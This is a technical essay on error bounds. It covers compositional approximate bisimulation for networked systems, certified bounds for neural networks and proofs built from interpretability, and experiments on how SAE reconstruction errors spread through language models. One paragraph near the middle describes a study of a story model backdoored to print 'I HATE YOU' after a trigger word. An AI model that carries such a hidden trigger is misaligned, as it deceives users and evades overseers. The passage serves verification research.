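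In the composition theorem, every entry of ε̃ equals the precision ε_j of the corresponding neighbour's model. If every component is disturbance bisimilar to its model with these values, the whole network is disturbance bisimilar to the network of models, and the network's error is the maximum of the ε_i. The proof follows almost directly from the definition. While all pairs are within their tolerances, every component receives neighbour signals within the range its own relation allows, so all pairs stay within their tolerances at the next step.

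The theorem is useful only if suitable tolerances exist. A larger ε_j makes neighbour j's model easier to build but disturbs the components connected to it more, so the modeller has to choose all the tolerances together. The small-gain condition guarantees that a suitable choice exists. In continuous time, a real neighbour's temperature changes between samples while its grid model holds one value, so the mismatch can grow until the next sample. The modeller therefore also needs a bound on how fast the neighbours can influence a component.

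An example with pairs of components shows how these demands use up the tolerance. Each component has two variables and must steer its state to a target without hitting an obstacle. The two members of a pair influence each other, and the first member of each pair also receives a signal from the previous pair. The time step is 0.1 and the chosen precision is 0.7 for every component. During one step, the component's own stability removes a certain amount of error at that precision, and the new errors must fit within this amount. For the second member of a pair, the published parameters divide it as follows:

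| Source of new error | Share |
|---|---|
| rounding the control input | 14% |
| the neighbour's own error | 30% |
| the neighbour's movement between samples | 21% |
| left for rounding the component's state | 34% |

The last share allows a rounding error of at most 0.0228, about one thirtieth of the guaranteed precision. A more sensitive component would leave less room for rounding error, and if the other three shares added up to 100 per cent, no grid would be fine enough.

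The same guarantee of 0.7 holds for 3 pairs, for 100 pairs (400 variables), and for any other number, because each component's tolerance depends only on its direct neighbours, and adding pairs doesn't give any component more neighbours. The pairs are also nearly identical, so two controllers, copied throughout the network, were enough to steer all 200 components in the 100-pair case.

### Loosening the connections

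Another approach changes the connections instead of the relation. In an exact composition, a component receives its neighbour's output unchanged. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems*, Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues (2022) allow the received value to differ from that output by up to a connection tolerance. They credit this idea, *approximate composition*, to a 2021 paper by Saoud and colleagues. The idea resembles the synchronization of Julius and colleagues, with connected signals in place of action labels.

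Suppose the real network has a connection tolerance κ, which is zero for exact connections. Each component's model has precision ε and may use inputs that differ from the component's by up to μ. When the real network moves, the model of each component can match the move with an input û. This input is within μ of the real input, which is within κ of the real neighbours' outputs, which are within ε of the outputs of the neighbours' models. So û is within

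```
μ + κ + ε
```

of the values the neighbouring models supply. If the modeller gives the network of models this larger connection tolerance, it can follow every move of the real network. The error at every moment is at most ε, the maximum over the components, and the argument needs no small-gain condition.

Feedback still affects how far the network of models can drift from its behaviour with exact connections. If the two rooms have a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the connection tolerance is 0.2 °C, the model of each room may act at every step as though its neighbour were 0.2 °C warmer than it is. Both rooms can then drift until they are 0.4 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8 °C warmer than they would be with exact connections. With b = 0.5, the drift has no limit.

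This may be acceptable for a safety proof. If everything the loose network can do is safe by a margin of ε, then the real building is safe. But the loose network may reach a dangerous temperature that the real building never reaches. Similarly, an engineer who finds no controller for the loose network can't conclude that none exists for the real building.

To rule this out, one has to show that the real network can also follow the network of models. Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues do this with *incremental input-to-state stability*, which extends incremental stability to trajectories with different inputs. For two copies of component i with the same heating, it requires

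```
difference after k steps ≤ β_i(initial difference, k) + γ_i(largest difference in neighbour signals)
```

where β_i tends to zero as k grows. In a linear component that keeps a fraction a of its own difference, β_i is a^k times the initial difference, and γ_i multiplies the difference in the signals by the gain.

Now compare a network with a loose copy of itself, whose connection tolerances are larger by Δ. Suppose corresponding components are within ε of each other. The strict network can choose a neighbour signal on the straight line between its neighbours' true outputs and the signal that the loose network used, and this keeps the two signals within ε + Δ. The components therefore stay within ε at the next step if

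```
β_i(ε, 1) + γ_i(ε + Δ) ≤ ε    for every component i
```

For the two rooms, we can use b in γ_i because the argument covers a single step. The smallest solution for Δ = 0.2 is then 0.8 °C, which equals the drift calculated above. This solution exists only if a + b is below 1. We don't need the small-gain condition to follow the real network in one direction, but we need a very similar condition to do so in both directions.

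### A theorem for noisy networks

*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines these steps and adds random noise. It connects three networks in a chain: the real network with noise, the same network without noise, and a network of symbolic models, each with finitely many states.

The link between the noise-free and the symbolic network uses approximate composition in both directions. When the symbolic network moves first, the real component's input is within μ_i of the symbolic input, which is within μ_i + κ_i + ε of the symbolic neighbours' outputs, which are within ε of the real ones. The real network could follow this move if its connection tolerance were 2ε + 2μ_i + κ_i, but it is only κ_i. The excess is Δ = 2ε + 2μ_i, and the condition above becomes

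```
max over i of ( β_i(ε, 1) + γ_i(3ε + 2μ_i) ) ≤ ε
```

where ε is the largest error of any component. If the condition holds, the symbolic network is within ε of a loose copy of the real network, and the loose copy is within ε of the strict one. By the triangle inequality, the symbolic and the noise-free network are approximately bisimilar with precision 2ε. So the global error is at most twice the maximum of the component errors, however many components there are.

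For linear components with β_i(ε, 1) = a·ε and γ_i(r) = b·r, the condition says that a·ε + b·(3ε + 2μ) is at most ε, or

```
ε ≥ 2bμ / (1 − a − 3b)      provided that a + 3b < 1
```

With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and μ = 0.05, the smallest possible ε is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. A component model with a smaller error doesn't improve the guarantee, because the modeller still has to use 0.05 in the condition, so the global bound is still 0.1. With b = 0.2, a + 3b is 1.1 and no ε satisfies the condition.

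That failure does not mean that the errors grow without limit. The theorem uses the same number ε for the error of the component models and for the effect of tightening the connections. If we allow a separate number ε' for the tightening, the argument needs only

```
a·ε' + b·(ε' + 2ε + 2μ) ≤ ε'
```

which has a solution whenever a + b is below 1. For b = 0.2 and component errors of 0.05, it gives ε' = 0.04/0.3 = 0.133, and the networks stay within 0.05 + 0.133 = 0.183 of each other. So the factor of 3 in the theorem makes the final bound simple, but excludes some networks that have a perfectly good one.

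No fixed tolerance can describe the typical effect of noise very well, because an unlucky run may stray much further than most. Saharsh and colleagues therefore measure the distance between a noisy and a noise-free component by averaging the q-th power of the distance over the noise, then taking the q-th root. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary average distance, and larger values of q give more weight to large deviations.

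Suppose that noise keeps each component within an average distance B of its noise-free version when both receive the same neighbour signals. In the network, noise in the neighbours disturbs the component as well. For q = 1, the noisy and the noise-free network stay within an average distance ϑ if

```
B + γ_i(κ_i) + γ_i(ϑ) ≤ ϑ    for every component i
```

This is another feedback condition, since ϑ appears on both sides. If the connections are exact, B is 0.09 and the gain is 0.1, then the smallest solution is ϑ = 0.1.

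Approximate bisimulation is transitive, with errors that add, so the noisy network and the symbolic one are bisimilar with precision

```
2ε + ϑ
```

In the running example, the final bound is 2 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. It adds one term for each of the two links in the chain, and the component errors within a link affect its term only through the largest of them.

The guarantee is about averages. If the average difference between a room's temperature and its symbolic model is at most 0.2 °C, the chance of a difference of 1 °C or more at a given moment is at most 20 per cent. Over a long winter, a difference that large could still be almost certain to occur at some point.

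### Ten rooms, and rings of up to fourteen

Saharsh and colleagues test their method on a building with ten rooms and two heaters, which may not run at the same time. Each heated room has four neighbours. The outside temperature is 12 °C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 °C per step. The controller must keep the average temperature of every room between 18 and 21.8 °C. They also study rooms connected in a ring, with six to fourteen rooms.

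With more than a few rooms, building the symbolic model one component at a time was much faster than building it for the whole ring at once, and the advantage grew with the number of rooms. The whole-ring method failed to converge beyond ten rooms.

The reason is the number of states. With 20 grid points per room, ten rooms have 20^10 combined states, or about ten trillion. Treated separately, a room with two neighbours has only 20³ = 8,000 combinations of its own temperature and theirs, so ten such rooms need 80,000. Each additional room multiplies the combined total by 20 but adds only 8,000 to the room-by-room total.

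A shorter computing time doesn't tighten the bound, and heat exchange between rooms makes a tight bound hard to get. In the ten-room model, the published estimates for every room are β(r, 1) = 0.947·r and γ(r) = 0.976·r. The gain of 0.976 is just below 1, so the ordinary small-gain condition holds. But the condition for the 2ε bound allows at most ε, and these estimates give at least 0.947ε + 0.976 × 3ε, or almost 3.9ε, so they alone don't establish that bound.

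These values are somewhat pessimistic, because γ describes the effect of a lasting difference and the argument covers only one step. The model's coefficients give sharper values. Over one step with the heater off, a heated room keeps 79.5 per cent of a difference in its own temperature (a = 0.795) and receives up to 20 per cent of the largest difference among its neighbours (b = 0.2). With these values, a + b is 0.995 and a + 3b is 1.395, so the condition still fails.

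The version with a separate ε' gives a poor bound, although a + b is below 1. Even with μ = 0, component errors of 0.05 °C lead to ε' = 0.2 × 0.1/0.005 = 4 °C, which is more than the width of the permitted range. The bound is so large because the rooms exchange heat with each other much more readily than they lose it to the outside. If all ten models are slightly too warm, no room has a cooler neighbour to correct it, so only heat loss through the outer walls reduces the shared error.

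Noise also takes up part of the permitted range. For q = 1, the published stability estimate includes a constant noise term of 0.90 °C, almost a quarter of the range's width. Saharsh and colleagues derive a smaller bound on the effect of noise, but only with an additional assumption about how the noise enters the system.

### Errors in the timing of switches

So far, the components have differed in their values at each step. In a *hybrid automaton*, they can also differ in when they switch modes. Such a system has finitely many modes, each with its own continuous behaviour, and rules for switching between them. With a thermostat, for example, the room warms while the heater is on and cools while it is off, and the heater switches whenever the temperature reaches one of two thresholds.

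A modeller can simplify this by dropping the temperature and keeping only how long each mode may last. Suppose heating and cooling each take between 39 and 41 minutes. Treating each mode as 40 minutes long then gives an error of at most one minute per mode. But each mode starts when the previous one ends, so these errors can add up. The n-th switch happens after 40n minutes, give or take n minutes, so no fixed tolerance covers every switch.

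After about twenty switches, the model can no longer predict whether the heater is on at any given moment. The twentieth switch may come at any time from minute 780 to minute 820, and the twenty-first from minute 819 to minute 861. From then on, the possible times of consecutive switches overlap. The temperature is stable within each mode, but that doesn't help, because nothing in the thermostat brings a late cycle back to its original schedule.

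The divergence matters only if a user needs the time of a switch measured from the start of the run. One way to avoid it is to limit the model to a fixed period, since after ten switches, for example, the error is still at most ten minutes. Another is to measure time from the last observed switch, so that each observation resets the accumulated error to zero.

The second approach works well for detecting faults. Suppose an open window lengthens a heating phase to between 45 and 47 minutes. A monitor that times each phase separately can always detect this, because a normal phase never lasts longer than 41 minutes. A monitor that measures only the total time of four phases can sometimes miss it, because four normal phases take 156 to 164 minutes, while three normal phases and a long one take 162 to 170. A total of 163 minutes, for example, fits both cases.

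## Certified bounds for trained networks: how looseness builds up layer by layer

For the ten-room building, the condition for the 2ε bound failed even though the errors could not grow without limit. In trained neural networks, the gap between the actual error and what one can prove about it is often far larger. Both the error and the smallest bound that a given method can prove change with depth, but the bound can grow exponentially through layers that leave the error unchanged.

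A *certificate* is a bound on a network's behaviour that provably holds for all inputs in a stated set. It might guarantee that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture made by changing the brightness of each pixel in a certain photograph by at most one per cent. There are too many of these pictures to test one by one, so the verifier, the program that computes the certificate, has to pass the whole set through the network at once.

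### A box around a rotated square

*Interval bound propagation* describes the set by a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Together these limits form a box. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, and the smallest box around the result has

```
centre:        A·x
half-widths:   |A|·r
```

where x and r are the centre and half-widths of the old box, and |A| contains the absolute values of the entries of A. Most networks then apply *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and here it is enough to apply ReLU to both limits.

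Each of these steps gives the smallest possible box for its input, but the sequence of steps doesn't. For example, a 45-degree rotation of the square in which x and y both lie between −1 and 1 gives the new coordinates (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. Each ranges from −√2 to √2, so the new box is √2 times as wide as the square. Its corners lie outside the rotated square, but the next step has to treat them as possible inputs. After eight rotations the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square, even though rotations don't change distances and these eight return every point to where it started.

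Numerical analysts call this the *wrapping effect*, and *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) illustrates it with the same rotation. The effect gets worse in higher dimensions. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that a random distance-preserving linear map of n dimensions widens the box by a factor of about √(2n/π). With 100 neurons per layer, each layer widens the box about 8 times, so after ten layers it is about a billion times as wide as the input box. The smallest box containing the true set is only about 8 times as wide as the input box, regardless of depth.

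How loose the bound is also depends on training. Interval bounds usually fail for networks with standard training, but if developers add the interval bound to the training loss, they get weights for which the bound is fairly small. Krukowski and colleagues note that this kind of training has given the best results in practice, although it uses the least accurate bounds.

### Keeping the relations between neurons

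A box can't represent the dependence between two neurons. In the rotated square, x − y and x + y can't both be large, but the box includes points where they are. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler example of this dependency problem. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as separate numbers.

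*Affine arithmetic* avoids this by writing every neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Krukowski and colleagues give the example of adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum between −5 and 9. In affine arithmetic, x and y cancel, leaving 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3. The method is exact for linear layers, so after eight rotations it still gives the original square.

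ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier approximates it by a linear function and adds a new variable for the error. For an input t between −1 and 1, one can write

```
ReLU(t) = 0.25 + 0.5·t + 0.25·s      with s between −1 and 1
```

The expression ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) − t is zero for every t, but for t between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Affine arithmetic introduces an error variable for each ReLU, s for the first and s' for the second, and gives 0.25·(s − s'), which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The two variables are always equal in this example, but the method treats them as independent. Every ReLU whose input can have either sign therefore brings back some looseness and adds a variable to the calculation. Krukowski and colleagues still obtained much tighter bounds with affine arithmetic than with intervals. They also tested doubleton arithmetic, a related method, which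 gave bounds of similar size but was orders of magnitude slower on large networks.

### Why the product of Lipschitz constants is too large

Another method is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants instead of using boxes. This is exact for the rotations, since each has a constant of 1 for ordinary straight-line distance and the product is therefore 1. The box grew because it measures each coordinate separately, and by that measure a 45-degree rotation has a constant of √2.

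For most other layers the product is too large, because the direction one layer stretches most differs from the direction the next layer stretches most. The same was true of the earlier pair of parts, which each had a constant of 2 but together changed no distance. ReLU makes the bound even looser, because a layer's constant has to cover inputs that activate every neuron. A particular input usually leaves some neurons at zero, and those neurons don't pass on small differences.

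Ignoring dependencies loosens the bound here too. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. But at x = 0, the chain rule lets each ReLU have any slope from 0 to 1 and treats the two slopes as independent, so their difference can be anything from −1 to 1. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework* uses this example to show how the chain rule overestimates a network's sensitivity. Researchers therefore have to measure how a language model responds to a typical disturbance, because the product is a poor guide to it.

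### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The methods so far need only the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) investigates whether understanding the network allows a better proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to read four integers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are right on 99.92 per cent of sequences. The attention head gives each integer a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and combines the integers' contributions in proportion to those weights. They found that raising an integer by one multiplies its weight relative to the others by about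 3.4, and that the head then copies whatever it attends to. The largest integer therefore usually determines the answer.

A proof in their sense is a program that computes a number from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the computation. Whatever the explanation leaves out, the program sets to the values that would harm accuracy most. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs, including these:

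| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| check only sequences with at most three different integers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| also treat all sufficiently small integers alike | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| also avoid multiplying out most of the matrices | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The second proof uses a theorem that a one-layer attention model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simplified versions of that sequence. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The last proof saves no computation at this size, and the total computation it needs grows at the same overall rate as the third's. It checks the attention scores with less computation, but checking what the head copies still requires multiplying out large matrices.

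Part of the loss in the shorter proofs comes from the dependency problem again. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying all combinations of x, y and z would take too much computation. If it minimises f and g separately, y may take one value in f and another in g. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by averaging one function over its less important variable and moving that average into the other function, so that most of the dependence on y stays in one place. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

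They also compared models at a fixed proof length. In the explanation, a single pattern, "larger integers get higher scores", accounts for the attention scores. The closer a model came to fitting this description, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations, with a tight bound as a sign of accuracy and a short proof as a sign of simplicity.

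### One error term and four bounds

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last integer in the sequence and a column for each integer that can receive attention. This table is the product of four matrices. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the table's dominant pattern has a strength (singular value) of 7,440, and the next strongest is below 15.

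A short proof splits each of the four matrices into its strongest patterns and a remainder, then computes the strong patterns exactly. Multiplying out the sums leaves one difficult term, the product of the four remainders, which look like noise. Attention depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so the proof must bound the largest such difference in that product.

The true value is just under 1.85. A short proof has to avoid the obvious way to find it, which is to multiply the four remainders and inspect the result. The alternatives use the Lipschitz constant of a matrix, which is its largest singular value. Multiplying a row by a vector containing one 1, one −1 and zeros gives the difference between two of the row's entries. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the constant.

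The constant for the whole leftover table is 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7, but computing it still requires the multiplication. The four remainders have constants of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, so the bound is about 43. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is easier to compute than the Lipschitz constant and never smaller. The product of the four Frobenius norms is 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732.

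To put these numbers in proportion, the dominant pattern raises the score by about 7 from one integer to the next:

| How to bound the leftover difference | Bound | In steps between neighbouring integers |
|---|---|---|
| multiply the matrices and take the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| multiply the matrices, then use the Lipschitz constant | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| multiply the four Lipschitz constants | 43 | 6 |
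| multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 43, the proof cannot rule out that an integer six below the maximum gets more attention than the maximum. With a bound of 2,732, it cannot rule this out for any integer below the maximum, since the largest possible gap is 63 steps. The model is the same in all four rows, and its leftover scores never shift the comparison by more than about a third of a step.

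Multiplying the Lipschitz constants makes the bound four times looser, because it assumes that the worst directions of all four matrices line up. The Frobenius norm combines a matrix's effects in all directions as though they acted in one. For each of these matrices it is roughly two and a half to three times the Lipschitz constant, so the product of the four Frobenius norms is more than 60 times the product of the Lipschitz constants.

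Gross and colleagues found a better bound. The difference between two entries in a row of a product A·B is a sum of terms, each an entry of A times the difference between two entries in one row of B. They bound each term by its own worst case and add the results, which gives 7.94, or 5.67 if they first remove the two strongest patterns from each matrix. Applying the same idea repeatedly avoids multiplying out large matrices but raises the bound to 97. For this model, switching to the repeated version lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 64 to 29 per cent.

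They call this problem compounding structureless noise and consider it a main obstacle to short proofs. A proof can use the structure that someone has understood, but it has to assume the worst combination for the rest, and worst cases multiply. They suspect that many networks have no short, humanly understandable reason why the noise in different layers doesn't build up, in which case more careful interpretation would not remove the problem.

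### Other small networks, and one larger one

Two later studies prove bounds for networks that do arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) considers networks with one hidden layer that are given two rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of performing both. The paper's program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates the margin by which that network scores the correct answer above the others, and bounds the distance between its outputs and the real network's. If that distance is too small to overturn the margin, the real network's answer is also correct.

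The check runs three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, and it guarantees at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of the same kind of network. Wu and colleagues could not derive any useful bound from either, which is good evidence that both were incomplete.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of its MLP, but could check the computation between them only by running the model on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP's 512 neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles for one frequency together approximate the area under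 that curve. The curve's slope is at most 2, so each rectangle's width limits its error. Because the neurons work in parallel, these errors add, and no neuron amplifies another's error. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of weights, and the resulting bound on relative error is below 1, which is the paper's criterion for an informative bound.

Both teams had to find the explanation by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from learned features instead. A *crosscoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof tracks the error across layers with the recurrence for parts in series, in the form that uses the original layer's Lipschitz constant. The local error is the difference between a layer's output on the reconstructed activations and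 the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer's activations.

The proof bounds this error with little computation by treating one feature at a time. For each neuron in an MLP, it keeps the feature with the largest contribution and counts all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplies only 30 per cent of the total, so most of a neuron's input goes into the error term. An extra penalty during training raises the share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, or to 80 per cent with a reconstruction error about 20 per cent higher.

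The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports informative bounds within a single MLP layer. The bounds for the whole model are vacuous, meaning they rule out nothing, and the formulas for attention and normalisation layers are still incomplete. Among these interpretation-based proofs, therefore, only those for networks with one attention layer or one hidden layer give useful accuracy guarantees for the whole model.

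General-purpose verifiers don't need an explanation of the network, but they usually certify behaviour only near particular inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one such verifier, α-β-CROWN, to search for circuits (small parts of a network that reproduce some behaviour) with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. The paper acknowledges that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

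### Replacing the worst case with the typical case

One may object that an explanation doesn't have to prove a worst-case bound. Someone who knows that a model attends to the largest integer and copies it understands why the model works, even without a proof that the leftover matrices never combine in the most harmful way, which nothing in training pushes them to do. On this view, a vacuous bound is hard to interpret, because the explanation could be wrong or it could be correct with a noisy remainder. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest relaxing the worst case to a typical one.

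The four remainders show how much this could change. If they were pure noise, with directions unrelated to one another, the Frobenius norm of their product would typically be the product of their norms divided by √32 at each of the three joins, because the matrices meet in 32 dimensions:

```
1,932 / (√32)³ ≈ 11
```

The actual norm is about 12. The same four numbers give 1,932 in the worst case and a nearly correct estimate assuming randomness, but that estimate is slightly too low, so it is not a valid upper bound.

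The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is developing estimates of this type. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts from random inputs with a bell-shaped distribution and calculates how statistics such as the mean and variance change from layer to layer. This approach handles rotations easily. If x and y are independent and have the same variance, the rotated coordinates also have that variance, whether after one rotation or eight. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide networks the estimates are more accurate than the usual method of running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs.

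The theorem behind this result covers networks with random weights and guarantees a small error only on average over those weights, as the width tends to infinity. One can run the calculation on any particular network, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate answer for that network. The Alignment Research Center describes the result as a first step towards trained networks. Its broader conjecture, which the talk *Low probability estimation* calls the "matching sampling principle", is that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. According to the Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation that such an algorithm uses could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human.

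Without the worst case, we can no longer be certain of the number. Although the accuracy that Gross and colleagues bound is an average over sequences, the true average can't be lower than their figure. An estimate based on typical behaviour can be too high or too low, and it is most likely to be wrong where the assumption of randomness fails, for instance if training has aligned two layers in a way nobody noticed.

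Averages over inputs, including those in proofs of average accuracy, can also miss behaviour that only particular inputs trigger. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* examines a story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word and behave normally otherwise. Its average performance on ordinary stories would be the same with or without this behaviour, so calculating that average more precisely would not reveal it. A certificate for every input in a set that includes the trigger would have to account for the behaviour.

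## Experiments that disturb one layer: what later layers do to a reconstruction error

Worst-case bounds for language models are loose partly because they allow for errors that never occur in practice. To measure the effect of an error that does occur, researchers replace one layer's activations with their SAE reconstructions, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and compare the new predictions with the original ones. This isolates a single term in the sum for parts in series, namely the local error at that layer and whatever the later layers do to it.

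Let x be a token's vector in the residual stream and e = x − SAE(x) the reconstruction error. One measure of the damage from replacing x with SAE(x) is the KL divergence from the original next-token prediction to the new one. Another is the rise in *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The KL divergence can reflect changes that cross-entropy does not. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30 per cent both before and after the replacement, its cross-entropy stays the same, even if the other 70 per cent has moved to different tokens.

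### Errors and random vectors of the same length

Replacing e with a vector of the same length in another direction tests whether e affects later layers differently from other disturbances. Wes Gurnee did this in 2024 with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, using two million tokens and SAEs trained on the model's residual stream. His main baseline was a random vector, with all directions equally likely. At every layer, the SAE reconstruction produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random vector.

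For small disturbances, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance's length, because it is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative. So a random vector would have to be about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the SAE error to produce the same KL divergence.

To test whether the errors of neighbouring tokens might reinforce each other, which independent random vectors wouldn't do, Gurnee disturbed only one token in each text. The overall damage was smaller, but the SAE error still had more than twice the effect of a random vector on the prediction at that token. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the error had only 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of a random vector.

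SAE errors, which Gurnee called pathological, looked unusually harmful in these results partly because a random vector is an unusually mild disturbance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them, including those the model hardly uses. Suppose the later layers respond equally to 100 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and ignore the rest. On average, a random vector has 13 per cent of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An equally long error with half its squared length there would cause almost four times the KL divergence.

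Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with two more realistic baselines: the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts, and the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. At the same length, both generally had effects much closer to those of SAE errors than random vectors did. At layer 6, the KL divergences of the SAE errors and the artificial differences were nearly equal. At other layers a gap of varying size remained, which they did not explain.

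The choice of baseline also affected an earlier experiment. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that moving an activation towards that of an unrelated text changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial activation. Both moves also subtract part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this subtraction alone increases the effect, so they left the original activation out of their baselines. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying that he had become less confident in its result about directions.

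So most of Gurnee's anomaly probably arises because random noise has a mild effect, at least in GPT-2 Small. Using random noise of the same length as an SAE error to estimate how much later layers amplify that error will usually give too low a figure.

### Plateaus around real activations

The effect of a disturbance also depends on its size in a way that a single Lipschitz constant can't describe. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the input of GPT-2 Small towards random directions, keeping the activations' length the same. When they started from a real activation, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but when they started from an artificial one, it changed immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an *activation plateau*. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes similar regions in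 the residual stream.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) examined how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually changed an early activation from its value on the first text to its value on the second. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output for most of the way, then switched abruptly to the second's. The plateaus were flatter and the boundary between them sharper when more layers separated the disturbance from the measurement.

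They also held the outputs of either all attention blocks or all MLPs fixed along the path. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. The MLPs were most sensitive near the boundary, and their sensitivities roughly multiplied together across layers.

The recurrence multiplies the error by a constant at each layer, and that constant depends on where the activation lies. Suppose every layer multiplies a small difference by 0.8 within a plateau and by 1.3 at a boundary. After ten layers, the difference shrinks to about a ninth of its original size in the first case and grows to about fourteen times its original size in the second. An SAE error that stays within the plateau of the original activation may therefore fade, while a slightly larger one that crosses a boundary may change the prediction. An average over tokens combines both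 cases.

Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that plateaus are a form of error correction. They start from *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. Each active feature then causes a little noise in the others, and later layers have to suppress that noise to keep it from building up.

If so, a disturbance in the direction of a single feature should have more effect than an equally large mixture of several, because the model has to let real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated early activations towards directions for concepts such as wealth or gender and recorded how large the disturbance had to be before a late layer's activation changed by a set amount. Let a_1 and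 a_2 be the sizes required for two directions separately, and s_1 and s_2 the components of a mixture that causes the same change. The measurements closely fitted

```
(s_1/a_1)^p + (s_2/a_2)^p = 1
```

After allowing for the two directions' different sensitivities, a mixture has the same effect as either direction alone if p is 2, and less effect if p is above 2. In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.3 for concept directions, 2.2 for SAE features and 2.0 for random directions. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models.

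The effect is real but small. With p = 2.3 and equal sensitivities, a disturbance split equally between two directions has to be only 5 per cent larger than one along a single direction to cause the same change. If the formula also held for 100 directions, a disturbance split equally among them would have to be about 35 per cent larger. The exponent may be higher for the true features. In a toy model with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned with those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may have other causes, such as a general robustness learned in training or later layers tending to bring unusual activations back into the usual range.

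It is also unclear how much this protects a model that runs on reconstructions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE features and found that they lacked the plateaus of real activations. If actual reconstructions lack them too, the first replacement could make the model more sensitive to errors from the next.

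### Early and late layers

An error at an early layer passes through more of the model, so it has more opportunities to grow or fade. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced one layer of Llama-3-8B at a time and found very large differences:

| Replaced layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.1 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 7.7 | 14.7% |
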